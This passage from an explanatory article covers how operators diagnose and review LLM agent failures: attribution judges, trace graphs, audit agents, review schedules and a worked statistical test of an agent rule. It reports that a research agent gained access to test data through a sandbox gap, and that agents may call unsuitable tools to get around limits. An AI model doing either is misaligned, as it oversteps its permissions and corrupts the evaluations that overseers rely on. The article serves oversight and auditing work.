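The results on naturally occurring failures, such as those in Who&When, are a better guide to what an operator can expect. Some real failures can't be diagnosed from a text log alone. *Fine-MFA* (2026) covers 270 failed runs of agents that work with images, and in 145 of them a reviewer needed the images to establish at least one critical fact.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that probes of a model's activations recover more about the failure than the model's direct response does, so models may have more of the relevant information than their answers suggest. This fits ReCast's advantage over asking a model. Probing and ReCast both require access to activations, which users of closed models don't have.

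For now, an AI judge is most useful for deciding what a person should read. On traces from the Captain-Agent system, ReCast ranked the right step first 35.7% of the time and in its top five 78.0% of the time. Reading five steps and their surroundings takes far less time than reading a whole trace, though about one failure in five would still need a wider search. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends storing the automated proposal separately from the conclusion that a person signs. It would leave minor, temporary failures with only a tentative automated label. A wrong payment needs a person's conclusion, particularly if the judge attributed the error to the model and nobody has checked the harness.

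### From a conclusion back to its evidence

Reviewers often start with an agent's conclusion rather than a known failure, and want to know what supports it. With a trace in time order, they have to piece together the support themselves. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents software that arranges a trace as a graph. The lowest layer contains the original records. A model groups these into units of work, such as a command and its output, and then into phases such as inspection or validation. The model also adds typed links, which can connect a file to the command that produced it, the test that checked it and the claim it supports.

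In one of the two case studies, a coding agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for graphs, and its first version passed the tests. The agent then looked at how similar functions handle missing nodes, added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again. Its final message reported one passing run, but a reviewer could see in the recorded graph that the earlier run covered the main behaviour and the later test covered the safeguard.

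For tool choice, such links would let a reviewer go from the claim "the customer has no unpaid invoices" straight to the call that returned an empty list, and then to the candidates. The case studies do not measure whether this helps people find more errors or find them faster. A model infers the groups and most of the links and can get them wrong, so Kim and colleagues treat the graph as an aid and keep the original records one click away. If a link is missing, the evidence may still be in those records, so a reviewer has reason to check them.

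*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) measures how well an auditor can find false claims. The system it describes carries out scientific research over many rounds and saves every query, report and version of the code. Separate audit agents can read these records, trace a claim to its analysis and rerun the analysis. When the researchers inserted false claims, the auditor identified them with an F1 score of 96.5%. F1 combines the share of flagged claims that are false with the share of false claims that are flagged.

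People also benefited from being able to question an audit agent. The proportion of their reported findings that matched inserted errors was nine times that of participants who had only the paper and the code. The paper's abstract uses a different measure, 14 times as many valid errors as in manual review. Neither ratio shows what share of the errors the assisted reviewers missed, and inserted errors may be easier to find than an agent's own. The assisted group had both a fuller record and a model to search it, so the comparison is good evidence for the combination but doesn't show how much the record contributes by itself.

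### What late review costs

The audit agents in *DiscoveryAgent* also found that the research agent had gained access to the test data while developing a model, which makes the model's measured accuracy untrustworthy. The team located the round where this happened, restored an earlier checkpoint, closed the gap in the sandbox and reran the affected research. The checkpoint may have saved them from starting over. Auditing after every round would have limited the repeated work to at most one round.

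Nobody can roll back an email or a payment in this way. Suppose an agent completes 400 runs a day and makes a wrong payment in one run out of 200, or about two a day. A reviewer who reads the relevant traces every evening will find the problem after about two wrong payments, and one who reads them every 30 days may find it after 60. The records are equally detailed in both cases, so an operator should decide how often someone reads them as carefully as the operator decides what to record.

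Reviewers should first check the actions that could cause harm. An operator can have a person review every new kind of data-changing call on the day it occurs, and only a random sample of read-only calls each week. The sample should include runs that appear to have succeeded, because a customer who is wrongly told she owes nothing is unlikely to complain.

### Designing a test of a rule

Diagnosis may suggest a rule, such as allowing only one refined search before the agent must act, ask or finish. To test it, the operator runs the same tasks with and without the rule. The model version, system prompt, catalogue snapshot and budget should be identical, and the harness should reset the environment before every run. Alternating between the two versions makes it less likely that only one is affected if the provider changes its model or a tool fails halfway through the test. Any extra model calls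 the rule needs, such as those to judge search results, count towards the budget.

Five measures cover the main ways in which a rule can help or harm:

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Success | Tasks whose result passes a check that the agent can't alter |
| Repeats | Exact repeats per task, with proposed calls and executed calls counted separately |
| Calls per solved task | All calls on all tasks, including refused ones, divided by the number of tasks solved |
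| Wrong executions | Calls to a tool that didn't fit the need, with harmful calls listed separately |
| Early exits | Unsolved runs that the agent ended although a suitable tool existed and budget remained |

Proposed and executed repeats should be counted separately because a blocker like the one in *DeLoop* can reduce executed repeats without reducing proposed ones. A person has to judge which executions were wrong, ideally without knowing which version produced the trace. The operator should also choose the main measure before the test, because with five independent measures and a 5% significance threshold for each, a rule with no effect has about a 23% chance of appearing to change at least one.

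### An example with 200 tasks

In this invented test, the agent solves 120 of 200 tasks without the rule and 130 with it. Because both versions attempted the same tasks, the operator can sort them into four groups:

| | Solved with the rule | Not solved with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without the rule | 112 | 8 |
| Not solved without the rule | 18 | 62 |

The 174 tasks with the same outcome in both versions give no information about which version is better. The evidence is in the other 26, of which the agent solved 18 only with the rule and eight only without it. If the rule had no effect, each of these 26 tasks would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The exact paired test, a form of McNemar's test, gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 in either direction:

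p = 2 × [C(26, 0) + C(26, 1) + … + C(26, 8)] / 2²⁶ ≈ 0.076

C(26, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of 26. A useless rule would produce a result this uneven in about 8% of such tests. That is suggestive, but it is above the usual 5% threshold. It does not mean that the rule has a 92% chance of working.

Pairing the tasks makes the test more sensitive. Treating the two sets of runs as unrelated would give a p-value of about 0.30, because differences in difficulty between tasks would obscure the effect. A common approximation to the paired test, without a correction for small numbers, gives a p-value just below 0.05 here. An operator who tried both the paired test and this approximation and reported the lower value could claim a significant result from the same 26 tasks, so the test has to be chosen before the data are collected.

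The rule also reduced the average number of calls per task from 14 to 10. Calls per solved task fell by about a third:

without the rule: 200 × 14 / 120 = 2,800 / 120 ≈ 23.3

with the rule: 200 × 10 / 130 = 2,000 / 130 ≈ 15.4

Most of this fall comes from the shorter runs. If the agent had still solved only 120 tasks, ten calls per task would have given 16.7 calls per solved task, so the saving depends much less on the uncertain gain in success. It still needs its own margin of error, because a few very long runs could account for much of the average. The operator can calculate that margin from the difference in calls on each task.

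The averages don't show whether the agent made fewer calls on solved tasks, unsolved tasks or both. If solved tasks took eight calls on average in both versions, unsolved tasks would have taken 23 calls without the rule and about 13.7 with it. In that case, the agent would have given up sooner on the tasks it couldn't solve but become no more efficient at the ones it could. The operator may want that, but it is a different benefit from finding the right tool faster. Comparing calls on the 112 tasks that both versions solved would distinguish the two benefits.

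Chance variation between runs could also explain the 26 differing tasks. An agent given the same task twice may succeed once and fail once under the same rules. Running the version without the rule a second time shows how much the results vary by chance. If its two runs differ on 24 tasks, most of the 26 differences are probably noise. Several runs per task would reduce the noise, but the analysis should still treat the task as the unit, because three runs on each of 200 tasks are not equivalent to 600 separate tasks.

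Adding more tasks would improve the test most. If the true rates match those seen here, where 9% of tasks were solved only with the rule and 4% only without it, the test needs a little over 400 tasks for an 80% chance of reaching the 5% significance threshold.

The eight tasks that the agent solved only without the rule deserve a full review with the five questions. If the search missed the right tool in most of them and the harness then refused another search, the limit is too tight, and allowing one more search might recover them. If the agent called an unsuitable tool just to be allowed to search again, the rule is causing wrong executions, and a single one that deletes a customer record could outweigh ten extra solved tasks. Even if none of the 200 test tasks produces a harmful call, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is about 1.5%, which would mean six harmful calls a day at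 400 runs a day.

A clear result would apply only to this model, this catalogue and this kind of task. A stronger model may need the rule less, and a larger catalogue may make a second search more valuable. The operator can keep the 200 tasks and repeat the comparison whenever the model or catalogue changes substantially.
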